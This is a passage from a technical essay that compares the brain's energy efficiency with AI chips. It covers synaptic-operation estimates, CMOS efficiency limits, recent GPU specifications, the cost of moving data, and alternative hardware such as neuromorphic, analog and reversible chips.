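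The budgets also give a rough check on the brain's efficiency without using Lennie's rate. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* puts the energy use of rodent grey matter at 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per neuron per second. At about 20 *kT* per molecule, that is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per neuron. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving four spikes a second, performs 4,000 to 40,000 synaptic operations a second. Each operation therefore uses 5 to 48 femtojoules, so one joule powers 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ of them.

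At one FLOP per operation, Carlsmith's central figure of 5 × 10¹³ falls inside this range. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because he assumes a lower firing rate and more FLOP per spike. The check also applies human synapse counts to rodent neurons, and it leaves out housekeeping, the work of keeping cells alive and repaired.

Estimates of housekeeping's share vary. *The restless brain* reports that 60–80% of the brain's energy goes to spike-driven signalling, though it advises caution about the figure. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, put the share directly related to information processing at only about half. They blocked one housekeeping process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much less oxygen the tissue used. Rebuilding the cells' internal scaffolding and making fats used a lot of energy, while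 making proteins used little. Counting only the energy for signalling would raise the brain's FLOP per joule by a factor of two at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many FLOP the brain performs.

Counting only the energy used for computation could change the result much more. Levy and Calvert estimated in 2020 that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 watts. Dividing by that instead of the whole brain's 20 watts would raise every FLOP-per-joule figure a hundredfold. But the brain can't compute without communicating, and a fair comparison would then also have to leave out the energy that chips use to move data.

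Their 2021 ratio of 35 to 1 between communication and computation is also hard to reconcile with the revised energy budget for grey matter. A neuron combines its inputs through the currents that arriving spikes set off. If those currents count as computation, then computation uses about half of the energy in the revised budget, but less than 3% under the 35 to 1 ratio. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites the ratio as evidence that the brain represents what it sees with a few neurons firing vigorously instead of many firing slowly. But the ratio is an estimate that depends on how one divides up a neuron's work, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of the brain.

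### Whether a FLOP and a synaptic operation can be compared

A deeper objection is that the brain doesn't perform FLOP at all, so no number of FLOP per joule can describe it. For example, a person who takes a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers performs one-sixtieth of a FLOP per second, and at 20 watts the brain uses 1,200 joules in that minute. By this measure, the brain performs less than a thousandth of a FLOP per joule, nearly 17 orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's central figure, and the Frontier supercomputer, at 80 billion FLOP per joule, is about a hundred trillion times as efficient as the brain.

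Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The low one is what the brain achieves on a task that suits it badly, and the high one is how much arithmetic a computer might need to imitate the brain's parts. Imitating parts can take far more computation than the parts perform. For example, Carlsmith applies his mechanistic method to a V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors switching up to 10⁹ times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per cycle, the method gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about 200,000 times what the chip can do.

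A real simulation of every transistor in the 6502, a simple early microprocessor, had a similar overhead. It ran a thousand times slower than the original chip, on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. The neuroscientists Jonas and Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulated 6502. They found interesting patterns in its activity but could not work out how it processed information. If these methods can't reveal the right level of description for a chip that people designed, they may not reveal it for the brain.

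The brain's redundancy makes an overestimate more likely. Single neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many of them to represent each quantity. In networks of thousands of neighbouring neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. Because a digital machine is nearly free of noise, it might need to compute only those variables. Carlsmith says he would look into this first if he had more time, because it could lower the estimates a lot.

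FLOP counts also exclude memory. Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapse strengths in his human-brain-scale simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every step. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are always sufficient. A chip rated at 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule might therefore use much more energy than a brain when running a brain-sized model, because it also has to fetch the weights from memory.

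Because of this objection, 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule can't be treated as a measured property of the brain, as its mass and power use can, but it is still a useful target for engineers. A chip that reached it, with enough fast memory that drew little extra power, could run a model needing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts. If a smaller model could do the same work, chips could match the brain's useful output per joule well before they reached the target. Christiano expected that, on at least some tasks, the brain's methods use most of its resources and are nearly as efficient as possible. If he is right, a much smaller model couldn't match the brain on everything it does, though it might still match it on most of the work people are paid for.

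## How efficient conventional chips are and how far they can go

A chip's operations per joule are much easier to establish than a brain's, because manufacturers publish their chips' speed and power use. It is harder to estimate how much further engineers can raise this figure. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concluded in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that conventional chips could become about two hundred times more efficient than the best chips of that year.

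### The trend since the 1940s

Computers of the 1940s used about 100 joules per operation, and AI chips of the late 2010s used around a picojoule (10⁻¹² joules), according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This improvement is called Koomey's law, after the researcher who measured it. Ho and colleagues report that FLOP per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since. The first rate multiplies efficiency by about 100 in a decade, and the second by 13.

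*Sustainable Computing* (2022) attributes the slowdown partly to the end of Dennard scaling, the practice of lowering transistors' voltage as they shrink. Lower voltages save energy, but leakage eventually stopped engineers from reducing them much further.

Supercomputers have improved at the slower pace. The most efficient machine on the Green500 ranking performed 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), which works out to a doubling about every 2.6 years. AI chips have improved a little faster, doubling their efficiency every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave a rate of roughly 40% a year in 2026.

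### Leading chips of 2025 and 2026

A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles, meaning how many bits represent each one. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second on up to 700 watts, so its efficiency is

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 700 W = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

The table gives the same ratio for newer chips, in trillions of FLOP per joule.

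| Chip | Maximum power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 | – |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 1,200 W | – | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | – | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 W (estimate) | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 W (estimate) | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 W | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
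| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 W (assumption) | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

These are all peak figures, which a chip reaches only when its arithmetic units never wait for data. They are also "dense" figures, which exclude multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Makers often advertise a higher "sparse" figure that includes them. For example, NVIDIA lists the Rubin at 50 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per second for running AI models, but its dense figure is 35 × 10¹⁵.

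The power figures are less certain than the speeds. NVIDIA states the maximum power of the Hopper and Blackwell chips, and Wccftech gives the maximum for the MI355X. The Rubin's 1,800 watts is an assumption NVIDIA uses in a datasheet to compare systems. heise online's *Microsoft Azure* gives speeds and estimated power for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft chips. It lists 880 watts for the Maia, while Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives 750. Using the higher figure would lower the Maia's calculated efficiency by 15%.

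The best figure for any precision rose from 2.9 trillion operations per joule on the H100 to 19.4 trillion on the Rubin, almost sevenfold in about four years. Much of that gain came from lower precision. At 16 bits, the Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 but draws 2.6 times the power, so it does only 1.6 times as much per joule. At that rate, efficiency would take about six years to double. Meta's MTIA chip had already reached 2.1 trillion at 16 bits in 2024, according to Epoch AI, only slightly below the table's best 16-bit figure of 2.3 trillion.

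These comparisons probably understate what engineers could have achieved at 16 bits, because chipmakers now design for the lower precisions their customers use. Blackwell Ultra, for example, is 50% faster than Blackwell at 4 bits but no faster at 8 bits, where it is less efficient. Google's next generation may bring a larger gain. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports Google Cloud's claim that it doubles the performance per watt of the TPU v7.

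Lower precision saves energy on useful work because neural networks tolerate it well. NVIDIA says its 4-bit format is nearly as accurate as an 8-bit one, often within about 1%. But engineers can't keep reducing precision for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved it twice, and two more halvings would leave one bit per number.

### The energy of a switch

Ho and colleagues estimate the efficiency limit for 4-bit operations at room temperature. Their calculation covers irreversible digital chips that keep memory separate from logic, so it leaves out analog and optical devices. They calculate the energy used by transistors and by wires, then check whether leakage matters.

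For the transistors,

energy per FLOP = energy per switch × switches per FLOP.

They estimate the energy per switch by taking the Landauer minimum and raising it by one to two orders of magnitude so that the transistor holds its state reliably. After comparing earlier estimates, they settle on a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, close to the 1 eV that Cannell allows for a reliable bit.

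Ho and colleagues estimate the number of switches per operation from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which take 368 transistors in standard designs. They reduce this to 300 because designers can save some transistors by optimising the whole circuit. Typically only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so their minimum is 30 switches per operation. For the maximum, they assume that control circuits and other overheads require ten times as many transistors and that all of them switch, which gives 3,000.

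AMD's MI455X chip, released in July 2026, has a lot of this overhead. By AMD's specifications, it has 320 billion transistors, runs at up to 2.4 billion cycles per second and performs 40.3 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per second. That is about 19,000 transistors for each operation it completes in a cycle, more than sixty times the 300 in the bare multiplier. If a tenth of those 19,000 transistors switch in each cycle, each operation takes about 1,900 switches, near the upper end of the range.

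Multiplying the lowest values together gives a limit of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule from transistors alone, and multiplying the highest values gives 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule.

### The energy of the wires

Each switch also has to charge at least one wire to pass its result on. The energy for this is

*E* = *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

where *C* is the capacitance per metre of wire, *L* the average length of a wire, *N* the number of wires charged per FLOP and *V* the voltage. Ho and colleagues use the same range for *N* as for the number of switches. They choose the other ranges as follows:

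| Quantity | Today | Least favourable future value | Most favourable future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m |
| Wire length | 240 nm | 190 nm | 12.5 nm |
| Voltage | 0.7 V | 0.6 V | 0.1 V |

A wire's capacitance per metre hardly changes as the wire gets smaller, and it stayed the same from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation could cut it by at most a factor of about four, so the tenfold improvement at the favourable end is optimistic.

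Wire length depends on transistor size. On the H100, the average wire is about 240 nanometres long, five times the gate pitch (the spacing between the control gates of neighbouring transistors). Ho and colleagues apply the same ratio to a pitch of 38 nanometres, which a 2022 industry roadmap projected for 2037, and to 2.5 nanometres, their lower bound for the width of a transistor.

The voltage has a large effect because the formula squares it. In theory, a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel most of the energy saving. Work on multiplier circuits found that total energy is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because below that the chip loses more to leakage than it saves. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.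 With the middle values for everything else, wires at 0.5 volts would limit a chip to about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, and at 0.1 volts the limit would be 25 times higher.

Ho and colleagues report a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule for wires alone. Those numbers match their formula only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring it gives a range of 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. If their final simulation contains the same error, its result is too low by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

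If the H100's 80 billion transistors were of an older type, leakage would consume about 520 watts, nearly as much as the whole chip draws. With newer FinFETs, whose gates wrap around a raised fin of silicon, it would consume only about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues leave it out of their model. This is reasonable at today's voltages but underestimates energy use near 0.1 volts, because leakage makes multiplier circuits use more energy below 0.2 volts.

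### A limit about two hundred times above the H100

To combine these ranges, Ho and colleagues draw random values from each, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and allow for some of the values to be correlated. The central result is

4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per joule,

or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five. One standard deviation either side therefore runs from 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

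They can't compare this directly with the H100, which has no 4-bit arithmetic. They assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so one 16-bit operation takes as much as sixteen 4-bit ones. The limit for 16-bit operations is then

4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 = 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule,

which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². They describe this as a 50% chance that progress will stop after a further 207-fold improvement.

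How much of that room chips have used since depends on the precision at which one measures it:

| Precision | Limit (FLOP per joule) | H100's distance from the limit | Rubin's distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 times | about 130 times |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 410 times | about 120 times |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | – | about 240 times |

The Rubin has therefore used up a factor of 1.6 of the original 207 at 16 bits and 3.4 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the remaining factor is larger than 207 because real chips gain less from low precision than the squared rule predicts. By that rule, an H100's efficiency is equivalent to 2.2 × 10¹³ four-bit FLOP per joule, which is more than any chip in the earlier table achieves. The Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic 8.75 times as fast as 16-bit, but the rule predicts 16 times.

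All three measures leave about seven or eight doublings. At one doubling every 2 to 2.7 years, chips would reach the central estimate in 14 to 21 years.

### What the industry expects

Shrinking transistors will probably provide only a small part of that gain. The names of chip generations no longer describe a physical length. Today's 2-nanometre class has a gate pitch of about 48 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's report on a 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre for chipmaking. Ho and colleagues give the same pitch for the 3-nanometre generation. The roadmap's "0.3-nanometre" class, due by 2038, will therefore not have parts a seventh of the present size.

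Wccftech describes a roadmap with somewhat later dates. Chips with transistors stacked on top of one another arrive in 2034, and stacking fits up to 80% more transistors into a given area. The 0.3-nanometre class follows in 2040, and transistors made from two-dimensional materials in 2043.

Packing transistors more densely shortens the wires but doesn't by itself lower the voltage. The projections that Ho and colleagues took from the 2022 roadmap show how little energy this saves. If the voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts and the pitch from 48 to 38 nanometres, with the capacitance per metre unchanged, the energy needed to charge a typical wire falls by a factor of

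(0.7 ÷ 0.6)² × (48 ÷ 38) = 1.7

by 2037. Most of the remaining hundredfold or more would have to come from less overhead per operation, better insulation and voltages well below those on the roadmap. Designers have the most control over the overhead. They can reduce it by specialising a chip further, at the price of limiting what else it can do.

The US Department of Energy's EES2 programme has a more ambitious target. It aims to make microelectronics 1,000 times more efficient by doubling efficiency every two years for two decades, according to SLAC's *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (2025). That exceeds the central estimate of how much more efficient conventional chips can become, so meeting the target would probably require other kinds of device.

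A recent paper, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, gives a much lower limit on efficiency. It puts the minimum energy for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation, or 10¹³ operations per joule, and concludes that the long trend in efficiency is flattening as chips approach this limit. But some chips already use less energy than that for 4-bit operations. At peak, the Maia 200 uses 74 femtojoules per operation and the Rubin uses 51. The paper cites Ho and colleagues for its minimum, but their figure is about 500 times lower.

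### The limit beside the brain

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The table compares this figure and the two ends of Carlsmith's mechanistic range with the Rubin and the estimated limit.

| Brain's FLOP per second | Rubin at 4 bits, peak | Limit at 4 bits | Limit at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 39 times better than the brain | 9,400 times better | 2,400 times better |
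| 10¹⁵ | 2.6 times worse | 94 times better | 24 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | 260 times worse | about equal | 4 times worse |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, conventional chips already nearly match its energy efficiency in raw arithmetic and could eventually be about 94 times as efficient, or 19 to 470 times given the factor-of-five uncertainty in their limit. If it performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same uncertainty means that chips may or may not ever catch up. The comparison therefore depends more on the brain's FLOP count than on any detail of transistor physics.

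The right precision for the comparison is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues consider 4 bits consistent with estimates of the brain's precision, while Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. The choice changes the chip's advantage by a factor of four.

*More than MACs* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation as the earlier check from rodent energy budgets, but gets a lower efficiency for the brain, 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey it cites fall below the low end of that range, but the Rubin's peak is within it, at about 10 trillion per joule, if a synaptic operation counts as one multiplication and one addition.

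At the 8-bit limit, a chip would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on 0.85 watts, which is within Cannell's range of 0.2 to 2 watts for the minimum power of a brain's wires and synapses together. The two results agree surprisingly well, given that Cannell starts from analog synapses and Ho and colleagues start from digital multipliers. In both calculations, the physical minimum for conventional devices is well below the brain's 20 watts. Cannell's pessimism about chips comes from a separate estimate that GPUs will improve only 10 to 100 times from their 2021 level. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is higher, but its uncertainty range overlaps with his.

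### The cost of moving data

Peak figures make chips look closer to the brain than they are in use, because they leave out most of the work of fetching data. Ho and colleagues list typical energies for modern chips:

| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 femtojoules |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 femtojoules |
| Reading one bit from external memory (DRAM) | about 5,000 femtojoules |
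| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 femtojoules |

Reading a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of the arithmetic done with it. An H100 at its peak uses about 0.7 picojoules per FLOP in total, so it has to use each number more than a hundred times for the reading to take less energy than everything else.

The Rubin must reuse weights even more to reach its peak. Each second, its memory can supply about 20 terabytes, or 40 trillion 4-bit weights, while its arithmetic units can perform 35,000 trillion FLOP. If each use of a weight takes one multiplication and one addition, the chip must use each weight about 440 times per read. A data centre can do this by running one network for hundreds of users at once.

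A chip serving a single user might use each weight only once each time it reads it from memory. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading a 4-bit weight takes 20 picojoules and allows two FLOP, which limits the chip to 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. That is about 1/200 of the Rubin's peak efficiency and 1/500 of the brain's, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain doesn't spend this energy because its synapses store the weights they use.

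Large systems lose efficiency in other ways too. AI training sometimes uses less than half of a chip's peak speed, according to *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025). Cooling, networking and other processors also need power. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU. Counting all of that power lowers peak efficiency from 19 to 14 trillion 4-bit FLOP per joule, and running at half speed on the same power would lower it to 7 trillion.

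*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a far more pessimistic figure of 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for whole systems, compared with 0.1 to 5 picojoules for the logic. The whole-system figure seems too high for efficient training, since an H100 at half its peak speed, with 30% added for the facility, would use about 4 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition together. A figure of 10 to 100 picojoules is plausible for work that reuses little data.

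Designers can also improve real efficiency faster than peak efficiency. NVIDIA claims that its Rubin systems produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as Blackwell systems on one large language model, although peak 4-bit efficiency rose only 2.3 times. This is NVIDIA's best case, but a large gain is believable because Rubin's memory is also about 2.5 times as fast as Blackwell's.

The largest omission from the estimated limit is the energy used to access memory. Ho and colleagues count mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and treat them as typical of the whole chip, which they acknowledge is optimistic. At their central estimate, the 20 picojoules now needed to read one 4-bit weight from memory would power about 94,000 operations. A chip whose arithmetic nearly reached the limit could therefore still fall far short of it overall, unless engineers make memory much more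 efficient or programmers find ways to use each weight tens of thousands of times per read.

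## Whether other kinds of hardware could arrive soon

Cannell limits his claim to conventional chips, so his near-term forecast would fail if some other kind of hardware reached volume production in time. The candidates include analog, optical, superconducting and reversible computers, chips with switches that work at much lower voltages, and neuromorphic hardware, which imitates features of the brain such as keeping memory and computation in the same place. But the neuromorphic chips with the best recent measurements are digital CMOS, so the usual limits on switches and wires still apply to them. They save energy by arranging the computation differently.

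### Memory next to the arithmetic

Fetching a weight from external memory can take hundreds of times as much energy as the arithmetic that uses it. IBM's NorthPole chip avoids this by storing a neural network's weights in 192 megabytes of memory spread among its 256 cores, much as a synapse stores its own weight.

DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran a language model with 8 billion weights on 84 NorthPole cards in six servers. The system drew 10.0 kilowatts and generated 10,341 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so each token took

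10,000 W ÷ 10,341 tokens/s = 0.97 joules.

The cards had a power budget of 50 watts each, or 4.2 kilowatts in all. The servers that held them, with their processors and fans, used the rest. Counting only the cards would give about 0.41 joules per token, less than half of what the whole system used.

Such a model performs about 16 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The system therefore achieved about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, about 3,000 times fewer than the central estimate for the brain, and ran at less than 1% of the cards' peak speed. This is partly because DeBole and colleagues aimed for fast responses, with a new token every 2.8 milliseconds for each of 28 users.

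NorthPole's other weakness is its memory capacity. According to DeBole and colleagues, a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards. At 4 bits per weight, the weights of a trillion-weight model would fill the core memory of about 2,600 cards, leaving no room for temporary data. The system was still a research prototype in late 2025, and its makers recommend it for small models for business use.

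SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, has 152 small processors, each with its own memory. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, measured 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for ordinary neural-network arithmetic with all the data already on the chip. That nearly equals the H100's peak of 2.9 trillion, although SpiNNaker2 uses an older manufacturing process. The Rubin's peak is 3.5 times higher.

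The chip is far less efficient when it simulates neurons. It can handle about 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, and it draws 1.25 watts when all its processors are running a standard test program. If it draws the same power when simulating neurons at that rate, it performs about 1.4 billion synaptic events per joule. The earlier estimate for the brain, based on rodent energy budgets, was 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ per joule, at least 14,000 times as many. SpiNNaker2 simulates its neurons in software, which makes it flexible but loses most of the possible energy savings.

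### How a twelvefold saving became less than twofold

The largest energy savings reported for neuromorphic chips come from small tasks that suit them. Loihi 2, an Intel research chip, has 120 cores that store their own data and send only nonzero values. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes using the chip to simulate the nervous system of a worm with about 300 neurons. The simulation used about 2,200 times less energy than one run with NEURON, a standard simulation program, on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer. Most of the saving came from speed, since Loihi 2 drew about half as much power but finished 1,200 times sooner.

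Nourse and Quinn (2026), in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, report a saving of 1,000 to 10,000 times on SpiNNaker2. Their network of spiking neurons generates rhythmic patterns that could control a robot's movements. In both cases the task was to simulate spiking neurons, which puts an ordinary processor at a disadvantage. A robot's designer could use a conventional control program instead, and Nourse and Quinn note that low-power processors already run such programs quickly and efficiently.

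A language model is a fairer test because people want its output whatever hardware produces it. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million weights, each limited to three values. The model has 24 blocks, each of which fits on one chip. They first measured a single block and estimated the energy for the whole model, then ran the full model on 24 chips. For comparison, a conventional model of similar size used 723 millijoules per token on a Jetson.

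| What the Loihi 2 figure covers | Energy per token | Jetson's energy per token, relative to Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one chip | 59 mJ | 12 times as much |
| Measurement on 24 chips | 405 mJ | 1.8 times as much |
| 31 chips, including missing layers (projection) | about 520 mJ | 1.4 times as much |

On the full system, speed fell from 71 tokens a second to 42, partly because the chips had to pass data to one another, and power rose from about 4 watts to 17. The measured version also lacked the layers that convert between words and the model's internal numbers, which Abreu and colleagues found would need seven more chips. The last row assumes that energy rises in proportion to the number of chips, but the researchers expect further optimisation to more than offset the extra power.

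The comparison with a GPU depends even more on how people use the machine. When an H100 ran the same model for a single user, it used about 10 joules per token, 25 times as much as Loihi 2. When it read a 16,000-token text, which lets it process many tokens at once, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2. Data centres keep their GPUs busy by serving many users together, so Loihi 2 saves energy mainly in small devices with one user.

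### Which features of the brain are worth copying

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (*Current Biology*, 2026), Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues look for the sources of the brain's low energy use in its architecture, signalling and ways of learning. They recommend borrowing biological principles where these help engineers, not imitating the brain for its own sake.

They note that the brain's energy use changes little from one activity to another. They suggest the brain may need less energy for active tasks because it makes good use of background processes that resemble rest. An AI system could also prepare for later work while idle, but there is less reason to do this in hardware. A resting brain still uses about 95% of the energy it uses during a task, so background work adds little to its energy use, but SpiNNaker2 with its processors switched off draws only 6% of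 the power it draws with all of them busy.

Sparse activity is easier to copy. At any moment most neurons are silent, and the brain spends little energy on signals from them. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the Loihi 2 language model to set small internal signals to zero. Any weight multiplied by zero is zero, so the chip can skip fetching the weight and multiplying it, and often skip sending the signal too. This removed about 80% of the multiplications in the layers that run on Loihi 2. Average accuracy on four language tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

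Richter and colleagues project that the sparse model would use 75 millijoules per token, but they have not measured this on the chip. They calculated it from the earlier measurement of 405 millijoules, assuming that running time falls in proportion to the number of multiplications and that power stays constant. The 59-millijoule estimate proved too low by a factor of seven when Abreu and colleagues built the full system, so the new projection also needs to be tested on a full system.

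Sparse activity can increase energy use on hardware that isn't designed for it. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with a conventional one of about the same size on an ordinary GPU. Based on rough power readings, the spiking model used about 2.8 joules per token and the conventional one about 0.9. GPUs work best on large, regular blocks of numbers, and the spiking model left much of the chip idle.

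*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) concludes that engineers need to design algorithms and hardware together around sparsity. It also recommends feedback, which lets the brain send a signal through the same layers several times. Current AI mostly adds more layers instead, which takes more memory and energy. Neither sparsity nor feedback requires a new kind of switch, so both could reach conventional chips fairly soon if the algorithms perform well at scale.

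### Analog and optical computing

An analog chip can multiply inside its memory. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The chip can therefore add a thousand products on one wire without moving any weights.

Analog hardware could use less energy than the limit for conventional digital chips, but only at low precision. Under Cannell's relation between precision and charge carriers, an ideal analog multiplication at 8 bits takes about 1 femtojoule, slightly more than the 0.85 femtojoules per 8-bit operation that follows from Ho and colleagues' limit for digital chips. At 4 bits, it needs only 256 carriers, or about 0.004 femtojoules, while the digital limit is about 0.2 femtojoules, 50 times as much.

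A converter usually has to turn the result into a digital number before it can go to the next part of the chip. If the converter uses 1 picojoule to read out a sum of a thousand products, it adds 1 femtojoule to each multiplication, about 250 times the energy of a 4-bit multiplication itself. Analog cells also differ slightly from one another and drift with temperature, so designers must correct the errors or train networks that tolerate them.

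Optical processors have a similar problem. They can multiply a signal by a weight with very little loss by passing light through a component that dims it by a chosen amount. But electronics must turn each input into light and turn the output back. At Cannell's example figure of 5 picojoules per bit, converting one 8-bit number takes 40 picojoules. The Rubin could do almost 200 multiplications and additions with that energy at its peak, so an optical processor would have to use each input at least that many times to save energy.

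Optical links are more practical between chips than inside them, because an electrical connection between chips already uses 1 to 10 picojoules per bit. Most wires inside a chip are too short to justify converting signals to light and back. Byrnes wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that nobody seemed to have even a roadmap for optical links that used little enough power to replace over 90% of a chip's wiring.

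### Superconducting circuits and the cost of cooling

A superconducting wire has no electrical resistance, and circuits built from such wires can send a signal as a tiny, fixed amount of magnetic flux. Frank told Open Philanthropy in 2020 that such circuits are fast and lose very little energy. But common superconducting circuits work only at about 4 kelvin, so a refrigerator has to pump their heat out to room temperature.

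Thermodynamics sets the least energy this takes. If the circuit gives off heat *Q* at temperature *T*cold, the total energy for the circuit and an ideal refrigerator is

*E* = *Q* × *T*room / *T*cold.

For 300 and 4 kelvin, the ratio is 75. The Landauer limit is also 75 times lower at 4 kelvin, so the two effects cancel and cooling doesn't reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Any gain must come from the superconducting circuit's low losses. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the circuit saves energy only if it gives off less than 1/75 of the heat of a room-temperature chip. Real refrigerators need several times more energy than ideal ones, so the circuit must give off even less heat.

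Superconducting logic could still meet that requirement, since ordinary chips lose far more energy than the Landauer minimum. But AI also needs large amounts of memory. If the memory stays warm, every wire between it and the processor carries heat into the cold space. If the memory is also cold, engineers need to build dense superconducting memory as well as logic. So measuring the logic alone isn't enough to estimate how much energy a whole machine would use.

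### Reversible chips

Reversible chips can use ordinary transistors, at least in their simplest form. When a chip connects a wire suddenly to its full voltage, it loses about half of *CV*² as heat. If the supply voltage rises gradually, the current stays small and the loss is about

*E* = *CV*² × *RC*/*t*

where *R* is the resistance, *C* the capacitance and *t* the charging time, which must be much longer than *RC*. With *t* equal to 100 times *RC*, the loss is 2% of that from sudden charging. The circuit can then return the stored energy to the power supply by lowering the voltage just as gradually. Byrnes considers such gradual charging unrealistic in present chips.

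By the same equation, running ten times slower reduces the loss tenfold, but doing the same work in the same time then requires ten times as many circuits. At the Stargate costs given earlier, electricity makes up only 7–10% of the cost of running AI chips, so an owner who bought ten times as many chips to save electricity would spend far more on chips than they saved. Reversible computing becomes attractive only if chips become much cheaper, power becomes very scarce, or engineers find a better trade-off between speed and loss.

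Reversible programs may also need more operations or memory than ordinary ones, because they cannot discard intermediate results. Frank said that researchers had barely studied this overhead. The best design would probably be partly reversible, to a degree that changes as the devices improve.

In 2020 the closest working examples he knew of were rudimentary systems such as simple oscillators. He thought the transition might take decades even after researchers solved the fundamental problems, because designers would also need new circuits, design tools and programming languages. He estimated that funders had spent tens of millions of dollars on reversible computing over several decades, compared with trillions on conventional computing. More money could speed up progress considerably, but his account gives no reason to expect a competitive AI chip within a few years.

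### Switches that work at a millivolt

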